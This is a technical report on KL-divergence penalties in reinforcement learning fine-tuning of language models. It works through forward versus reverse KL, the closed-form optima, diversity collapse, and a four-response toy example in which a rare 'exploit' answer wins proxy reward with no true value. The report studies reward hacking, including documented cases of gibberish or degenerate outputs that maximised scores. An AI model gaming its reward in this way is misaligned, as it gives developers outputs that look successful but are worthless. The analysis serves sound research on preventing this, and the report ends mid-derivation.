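# KL penalties toward a reference policy in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: forward and reverse KL and where training settles

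## Policies, rewards and the two KL divergences

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference model, most often a copy of the model that training started from. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. KL divergence is asymmetric, so comparing the trained model with the reference gives a different number from comparing the reference with the trained model. Both the direction of the comparison and the weight on the penalty affect the model that training produces.

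### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns to every situation a probability distribution over actions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how language models fit this scheme: the situation is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends there, because the response does not determine the next prompt. (Textbooks call a one-step problem of this kind a bandit.) The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is then the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so this probability is a product over the tokens:

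$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Its logarithm is a sum of per-token terms, which makes it cheap to compute.

The reward $r(x, y)$ is a number assigned to each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four candidate texts at a time and trained the reward model to score the chosen one highest. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores the response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. This reward is often 1 or 0, as in *SAGE* (2026).

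Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true value, which is the quality the score should track. If a checker uses only the last line of a solution, for example, a lucky guess gets the same proxy reward as a sound derivation. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true value, or that lower it.

### What reward alone does

Suppose training maximised the expected reward and nothing else. For one prompt, that quantity is

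$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

a weighted average of the rewards in which the policy supplies the weights. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, and it reaches the largest entry only when all the weight sits there. The optimum therefore puts the whole probability on the top-scoring response, and every other response, however good, gets zero.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Better exploration would not fix it, because the policy that maximises reward is the same however thoroughly training samples the alternatives. A perfect reward would not fix it either, because a model that can write only the best text has lost everything else it could do.

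One objection is that someone who wants a translation or a summary needs only one good output. Korbak and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that a full distribution gives usable information about the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. The second reply seems weaker here, because it applies to the most probable output of an ordinary model, while the collapsed policy picks the highest-scoring output. If the reward could be trusted completely, a single answer per prompt might be tolerable for some tasks.

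When several responses tie for the top score, a policy maximizes expected reward by putting all its probability on them, however it divides that probability among them. Ties are normal in RLVR, where every correct solution scores 1, so the objective gives no incentive to keep the variety of correct solutions the model started with. Diversity collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few responses although other good ones exist, can therefore happen without lowering the expected reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as a countermeasure that needs careful tuning.

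Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue passages from novels, with a reward from a classifier of positive sentiment. In their published samples, the model trained without a KL penalty continued three unrelated passages with the same string of gibberish, which contained "These These These sound flowed instantly". Its mean score was about +8.0, which corresponds to the classifier being 99.97% sure that the text was positive. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness itself, but it produced only slightly more varied gibberish with about the same score. Randomness was useful only if the text stayed close to English, and an entropy bonus does not distinguish English from gibberish.

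### The penalised objective

A reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ supplies that information. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts, where $D$ is some divergence between the two distributions and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. At $\beta = 0$ the degenerate optimum returns. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the policy cannot leave the reference at all.

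The coefficient $\beta$ has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward and $\beta$ by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A $\beta$ of 0.1 can therefore be a much stronger penalty in one paper than in another. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's samples, partly to keep values of $\beta$ comparable across training.

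In most work the reference is the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate example answers. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead writes the penalty against the recent policy that generated the current batch of samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same in experiments that train small models from scratch, where there is no earlier model to use as the reference. In those experiments, removing the penalty made the error rise during training when reward arrived only at the end of a sequence. This is evidence that the penalty can stabilise learning, but a reference that follows the policy mainly limits the size of each step, not how far the policy moves over the whole of training. Below, the reference is fixed unless stated otherwise.

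### Two divergences from one formula

The KL divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over samples from $P$. Putting the trained policy first or second gives two candidates for the penalty:

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

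Each divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Practitioners loosely call KL divergence a "KL distance", but Lambert points out that it doesn't meet the formal requirements for a distance.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy has moved to 0.5 and 0.5. The reverse KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 nats. The forward KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats. The table adds two policies that have instead moved toward the response with reference probability 0.9.

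| Policy (reference: 0.9, 0.1) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 1, 0 | 0.105 | infinite |

Either divergence can be the larger one. The last row, where the policy has dropped the rare response altogether, matters most for diversity. The reverse KL there is about a tenth of a nat, because it averages over the policy's own samples, which never include the dropped response. The forward KL is infinite, because it averages over the reference's samples, and one in ten of those has probability zero under the policy.

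The asymmetry reverses when the policy can give a response that the reference never gives. If the reference is (1, 0) and the policy is (0.9, 0.1), the forward KL is only 0.105 and the reverse KL is infinite. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) rule out this case in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* by assuming that the policy only produces responses the reference can produce. Real language models give nearly every token some probability, so these infinite values become very large finite ones.

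Splitting the logarithm shows that reverse KL equals minus the policy's entropy, minus the average log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's samples. Subtracting it from the reward therefore encourages randomness and text that is likely under the reference, an incentive that the gibberish experiment lacked. Forward KL equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the reference's samples, so penalising it trains the policy to imitate text from the reference. Ordinary reinforcement learning already produces the policy samples needed for reverse KL. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) stresses that an unbiased gradient of the forward KL requires samples from the reference instead.

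### A warning about names

Papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently. The usage above is common in recent work on language models, including *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Vojnovic and Yun instead use "reverse" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$ and "direct" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Their main finding about the penalty in a popular algorithm is that it behaves like "reverse KL" at the points where training stops, which means forward KL in the usage above.

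A subtler confusion arises when "forward KL" and "reverse KL" refer to a different pair of distributions. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL and supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL. That comparison is between the trained policy and either the ideal policy that training aims at or the training data. The reference policy appears only inside the formula for the ideal policy. The statement is correct, but it does not describe a choice between two penalties.

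In this report, reverse KL means $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and forward KL means $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$, even where a source uses the terms differently. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes forward KL as mode-covering, meaning that it keeps probability on every output the reference gives probability to, and reverse KL as more mode-seeking, meaning that it tolerates omissions. These labels describe only the divergences, and where training settles also depends on the reward and on $\beta$.

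### From melodies to GRPO

The penalty is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs and then fine-tuned it with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. They took the objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Their prior was a frozen copy of the pretrained network, whereas earlier work had used the previous iteration's policy or a uniform distribution. Their objective was $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and multiplying through by $c$ shows that $c$ corresponds to $\beta$. They also tried adding only the frozen network's log-probability to the reward, which omits the entropy term of reverse KL and makes the optimal policy deterministic. In a second experiment, on generating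 molecules, the network scored well by writing the single atom "N" repeatedly, or long chains of carbon, and Jaques and colleagues patched the reward by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent, since labellers judged only the style. Coherent text could still have objectionable content. In one accident, a bug caused a model to be trained overnight toward negative sentiment while still being held close to natural language, and by morning it wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text. According to Lambert, a KL penalty toward a reference policy remains the most popular form of regularisation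 in RLHF as of 2026.

Much recent work, especially in RLVR, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced with the DeepSeekMath model in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with 0/1 rewards, a correct response scores about 2.65 if the other seven are wrong and about 0.38 if only one is wrong. GRPO also applies a KL penalty toward the reference, and the penalty's behaviour depends on which estimator the code uses.

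With an ordinary reward, an ideal optimiser ends at a target distribution, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective. Under GRPO, the score of a response depends on the policy that generated the responses it is compared with, so the objective shifts as the policy learns. A more general way to describe where training ends is a fixed point, a policy that the expected training update leaves unchanged. When the reward depends on the policy, such a point is an equilibrium. Vojnovic and Yun formalise this for GRPO as a stationary policy, one that maximises the objective when the samples come from that same policy.

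### Four responses to one prompt

A toy case makes it possible to compare penalties with exact numbers. One prompt has four possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a common good answer | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B, a rare good answer | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| C, a common bad answer | 0.449 | 0 | 0 |
| D, a rare exploit | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |

The reference policy earns 0.552 in proxy reward and 0.55 in true value, so the proxy looks nearly perfect at the start. Training on reward alone moves all the probability to D, which scores twice as much as the honest answers but has zero true value. The exploit is easy to miss early on because a batch of 64 responses from the reference policy contains a D only about 6% of the time.

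Having both A and B in the example lets us consider diversity separately from hacking. Without D, every mixture of A and B is optimal under the reward alone, including one that never gives B. For a policy that always gives one response, the reverse KL from the reference is the logarithm of one over that response's reference probability: 0.69 nats for A, 3.00 for B and 6.91 for D. The forward KL is infinite for all three policies.

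## Where training settles under a reverse KL penalty

A reverse KL penalty gives the training problem an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

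The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Deriving the target distribution

Take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to one and maximise

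$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual device for maximising under a constraint. Add $\lambda(1 - \sum_y \pi(y))$ to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

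Because $\beta$ and $\lambda$ don't depend on the response, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every response at the optimum. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Solving for the log-ratio gives $r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula above, with $Z$ absorbing the constant. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

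Solving the same condition for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$, so an optimal policy and its reference determine the reward up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to derive direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Maximising reward as matching a target

Substituting that expression for $r$ into the objective gives

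$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence of the policy from the target. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this rearrangement as a complete proof of the optimum. The proof relies only on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so it needs no calculus.

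This divergence measures how far the policy is from the target, whereas the penalty measures how far it has moved from the reference. In the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is about 1.951, so the best achievable objective is $\ln 1.951 \approx 0.669$. The untrained reference has zero penalty, so its objective equals its expected reward, 0.552. It falls short of the best achievable value by 0.117, which is its KL divergence from the target.

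Dymetman proves that, among all policies with the same expected reward as the target, the target is the closest to the reference in reverse KL. Another policy with equal reward and a smaller KL would have a higher objective, which is impossible because the target maximizes the objective. Lowering $\beta$ step by step therefore traces out the smallest KL needed to reach each level of expected reward.

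Because $\beta$ multiplies the shortfall, a policy can be far from the target and still score close to the optimum when $\beta$ is small. Without the exploit D, the target in the example approaches a mixture of ten parts A to one part B as $\beta$ shrinks. A policy that always gives A then falls short of the optimum by only $\beta \ln 1.1$, which is about 0.0001 units of reward at $\beta = 0.001$. The optimum includes B, but the objective only very weakly favors keeping it.

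### Comparing two responses

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the target. The constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

Rewards enter only as differences divided by $\beta$, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing.

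When two responses earn the same reward, the reward term in their log-probability ratio is zero, so the optimal policy keeps their reference ratio at every $\beta$. If A is ten times as probable as B before training, it is also ten times as probable at the optimum. Weakening the penalty takes probability away from wrong answers, but it doesn't change the ratio between a common right answer and a rare one.

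With a 0/1 reward, the target approaches the reference conditioned on the checker accepting the answer as $\beta$ goes to zero. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this as a filter and explain its consequences for reward hacking. A wrong answer that the checker accepts earns 1, the same as a right answer, so its share of the accepted answers is the same as under the reference. If D earned 1 instead of 2, it would make up about 0.2% of accepted answers at every $\beta$. To dominate the target, an exploit must either outscore the honest answers or already be more common than they are under the reference.

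The ratio of two responses' probabilities under the target distribution grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses with equal reference probability and a reward difference of 0.1, at $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used. They give the ratio as $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ (the exact value, $e^{100}$, is closer to $2.7 \times 10^{43}$). A reward difference of 0.1 could be just error in a learned reward model.

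Long responses rarely have equal reference probabilities, though. If the tokens of two 500-token responses differ by 0.2 nats on average in log-probability, the totals differ by 100 nats, enough to cancel the reward gap entirely. The figure is therefore more useful as a measure of how heavily such a small $\beta$ weights rewards than as a prediction that one string will take all the probability.

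**The rank swap.** Suppose $y_1$ is more probable under the reference and $y_2$ has the higher reward. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the coefficient at which they change places:

$$\beta_{\text{swap}} = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

The higher-reward response becomes the more probable one under the trained policy only when $\beta$ is below this value. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. One had reward 0.75 and reference log-probability −4.05, and the other had reward 1 and reference log-probability −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$, and the more probable region did change between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

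They also turn the condition into a method by adjusting the rewards of all sufficiently good responses so that the target gives them equal probability. B would need a bonus of $\beta \ln 10$ (0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$) to become as probable as A. The method relies on the proxy to identify good responses. With a threshold of 1 in the running example, D would qualify too, and at $\beta = 0.1$ each of A, B and D would get about a third of the probability.

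An entropy bonus is a cruder way to change the ratio between equally rewarded responses. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus with weight $\eta$ makes the target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} \exp(r(y)/(\beta+\eta))$. With $\eta = \beta$, the ratio of A to B falls from 10 to about 3.2. But the exponent shrinks every probability ratio in the reference, including useful ones. Before accounting for reward, the ratio of A to the exploit falls from 500 to about 22.

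**Zero reference probability.** If the reference never gives a response, the target assigns it zero probability, whatever its reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers the extreme case, where the reference has no chance of giving a correct answer. Every policy at a finite KL from the reference then has no chance either, so they all earn zero reward and the KL penalty makes the reference itself the optimum.

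Actual language models do not reach this limit. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into token probabilities, gives every permitted finite text some positive probability. The target can therefore make even very rare successes much more likely. Under a 0/1 reward, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A one-in-a-million chance of success becomes 2.2% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.05$.

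Training rarely produces such increases, because a policy can't learn from a successful response it never samples. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues gave each question at least a thousand attempts. Questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of the questions it solved.

### The four responses solved

The formula gives the following optima for the running example.

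| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True value | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.070 | 0.230 | 0.004 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 0.33 | 0.844 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.713 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.212 | 1.21 | 0.78 | 1.39 |
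| 0.16 | 0.468 | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.485 | 1.48 | 0.51 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 0.976 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 6.64 |

As the penalty weakens, probability first moves from the bad answer C almost entirely to A and B, and the proxy reward and the true value both rise. As it weakens further, the exploit D becomes more likely than A, at $\beta = 1/\ln 500 \approx 0.161$. The true value falls from 0.78 at $\beta = 0.2$ to 0.02 at $\beta = 0.1$. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the proxy would see no sign of a problem.

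Differentiating the target with respect to $1/\beta$ explains the shape:

$$\frac{d\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r), \qquad \frac{d\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r, v),$$

where $v$ is the true value. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected proxy reward of the target never falls as the penalty weakens. The true value rises only while proxy and true value are positively correlated among the responses that the target currently produces. Near the reference that correlation comes almost entirely from the contrast between good answers and C, because D is too rare to affect it. The correlation reaches zero when D has become as probable as C, at $\beta \approx 0.33$, and there the true value peaks at about 0.93.

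The best coefficient therefore depends on how rare the exploit is, which nobody knows in advance. If D's reference probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the peak would move to $\beta \approx 0.15$, where the true value would exceed 0.99.

Once the exploit dominates, the penalty does little to preserve any other response. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target has an objective of 1.312, and a policy that gives D every time has an objective of $2 - 0.1 \times 6.91 = 1.309$, which is only 0.003 lower.

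### Whether training reaches the target

The formula holds for a perfect optimiser that can set each response's probability freely. Fan cautions that practical RLHF and RLVR algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate the penalised objective. Real models share parameters across prompts, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others.

Li and colleagues measured the effect in a setting small enough that they could compute everything exactly. They trained a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. If training had acted as a filter, the wrong answer's share of accepted responses would have stayed at its starting level of about 13%. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%.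 When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16%, with runs ranging from 2% to 56%. When they tripled the learning rate in that second condition, the average share ended 60 percentage points above its starting level.

Their explanation is that every problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on all problems, while every problem that rejects it lowers it. The objective here was expected reward alone, which favours no particular mixture of accepted answers, so the mixture the model ends with depends on the path of training. A substantial KL penalty would restore a unique optimum and might remove some of the drift.

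Even with separate parameters for each prompt, Li and colleagues show that gradient ascent on reward widens the gap between two equally rewarded responses, because the probability of the likelier one grows faster. This drift is proportional to the difference in their probabilities and to the remaining failure rate, so it fades as the policy makes fewer mistakes. In the running example, the ratio of A to B would rise above ten to one early in training, even though the target keeps it at ten to one.

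Researchers disagree about whether a model loses diversity because of the target distribution or because of the divergence that training minimises. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to the divergence. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, which lets a policy settle on part of the target and neglect the rest. They keep the filtered distribution as their target and train with a different divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of divergence matters mainly when a model is too inflexible to match its target, and that language models are flexible enough for the target's shape to matter more.

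That answer holds for a policy that has fully converged. Before convergence, Kruszewski and colleagues have a point, because dropping B barely lowers the objective when $\beta$ is small. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments also doesn't fully fit their account. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2", and all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer. Most of those runs, but not all, settled on the answer that the base model already preferred. A target that preserves the reference ratio cannot by itself explain a collapse onto the less likely answer.

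### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, the probability of each possibility before seeing some evidence, by the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the possibility were true. Rescaling the product gives the posterior.

The reference policy serves as the prior over responses. This is mathematically valid because any distribution can be a prior, but using this interpretation to justify the penalty also assumes that the reference is a reasonable starting belief about which responses are good.

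The evidence comes from an invented yes-or-no variable, $\mathcal{O}$, which equals 1 when a response is "optimal". Korbak and colleagues stipulate that $p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the target. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so at $\beta = 1$ the likelihood is the probability that the text is inoffensive.

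Bayes' rule then gives the posterior $\pi^*$, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ divided by its sum over all $y$. A neural network may be unable to represent this posterior exactly, so training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$ over the policies the network can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference. On this reading, the KL penalty is part of the definition of the inference problem and needs no separate justification as a fix for unstable training.

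Rejection sampling performs this conditioning literally. It draws a response from the reference, accepts it with probability $\exp((r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward, and otherwise draws again. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, it always accepts D, accepts A and B 37% of the time each and C 14% of the time, and accepts about one draw in four overall. At $\beta = 0.1$, it accepts about one draw in a thousand, and nearly all of the accepted draws are D.

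Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit in separating the choice of target distribution from how well training approximates it. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, the target itself is at fault, because perfect training would produce the exploit. The drift that Li and colleagues measured is a failure to approximate the target.

The premise that reward acts as evidence is the least secure. When the reward is a preference model's score, $\exp(r/\beta)$ need not be the probability of any event. Fan acknowledges this by calling the update "generalized" and the factor a "pseudo-likelihood". The developer also chooses $\beta$, which sets how strongly the reward counts, whereas an ordinary likelihood has no such setting. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on such choices. They add that it does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, reward during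 RLHF grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

A more practical problem is that the Bayesian reading favours responses whose rewards are more uncertain. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) treat each reward as a random quantity and apply this reading consistently, averaging the likelihood over the possible rewards. The effective reward becomes $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is never lower than the average reward. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response with an expected reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effective reward of 1.25, more than an honest answer in the running example.

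Hahami and colleagues derive protection against reward hacking by assuming instead that an adversary chooses the reward distribution and incurs a KL penalty for moving it away from the estimate. In the normal case, the correction has the same size but the opposite sign, so the same response counts as −1.25. This pessimism comes from robust optimisation, not from the Bayesian interpretation of the policy.

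### A distribution or a best action

Some alignment researchers object that one good answer can be enough, and question whether a posterior is the right goal. They argue that a model that has to act should choose the action that looks best given what it believes. Variety does help when sampling many attempts at a problem, but on this view the reward should encourage it directly, for instance by scoring each attempt on whether it succeeds where the earlier ones failed. Staying close to web text is at best a convenient substitute for such a reward. The penalty may still be useful in practice because it sustains exploration and keeps the policy from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up.

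Whether a model should stay close to its original distribution depends on what the model is for. If training on text is only a step toward building a decision-maker, closeness has no value in itself. But if the model is meant to report what is known, or to predict what people would write, the distribution is what its users need. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat pretrained models as predictors and list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty among the ways to extract a conditional distribution from one. They are less sure that the resulting models are still best understood as predictors.

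Defenders of the penalty also argue that it guards against bad feedback, which matters most on tasks where people cannot reliably tell a true answer from a persuasive one. This argument is stronger than the appeal to Bayes' rule because it applies even if nobody wants a spread of answers. In the running example, a policy that always gave A would have a true value of 1, better than any of the optima in the table. Those optima are safer than the policy produced by unpenalised training only because the proxy is wrong about D and the reference rarely produces D.

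## Where training settles under a forward KL penalty

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL changes the shape of the optimal policy. The best policy now divides each response's reference probability by the gap between its reward and a ceiling $\Lambda$, which lies above every reward:

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}, \qquad \Lambda > \max_y r(y)$$

Under reverse KL, each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by the same factor, whereas under forward KL the factor is modest for rewards far below the ceiling and very large for rewards just under it. As a result, forward KL leaves more probability on wrong answers when $\beta$ is small, and it can move a lot of probability to a rare response with the highest reward.

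### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt again. Part of the forward KL does not depend on the policy, so the objective is

$$J_{\text{fwd}}(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \pi(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, describe the first sum as a reinforcement learning term and the second as behavioural cloning, meaning imitation of the reference. Using $\Lambda$ as the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities add up to one, and setting the derivative for each response to zero, gives

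$$r(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \Lambda.$$

At the optimum, the left-hand side has the same value for every response. A response with a low reward therefore has a larger ratio of reference to policy probability, so the policy produces it less often than the reference does. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the formula above.

Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference ratio at every $\beta$, as they do under reverse KL. In the running example, A stays ten times as probable as B. The optimum therefore doesn't make rare correct answers more probable relative to common ones, despite forward KL's reputation for mode covering.

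Substituting the optimality condition back into the objective shows how much a policy loses by missing the optimum:

$$J_{\text{fwd}}(\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}) - J_{\text{fwd}}(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)} - 1 - \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)}\right]$$

For positive $x$, the expression $x - 1 - \log x$ is zero at $x = 1$ and positive everywhere else, so the optimum is unique among policies that stay within the reference's support (the set of responses it can give). Unlike the reverse KL loss, this loss is not a KL divergence from the policy to the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as constant reward, it also does not have the same gradient as a forward KL from any target that is independent of the policy.

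Under forward KL, the loss becomes infinite if the policy drops B altogether, but it grows only logarithmically as B's share approaches zero, so it protects B less than an infinite loss suggests. When the exploit D is absent and $\beta$ is small, a policy that cuts B to 1% of its optimal share and gives the difference to A loses about $0.18\beta$ under forward KL and $0.09\beta$ under reverse KL. At $\beta = 0.001$, both losses are below 0.0002 units of reward.

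### Finding the ceiling

The ceiling has to make the probabilities add up to one:

$$\sum_y \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)} = 1$$

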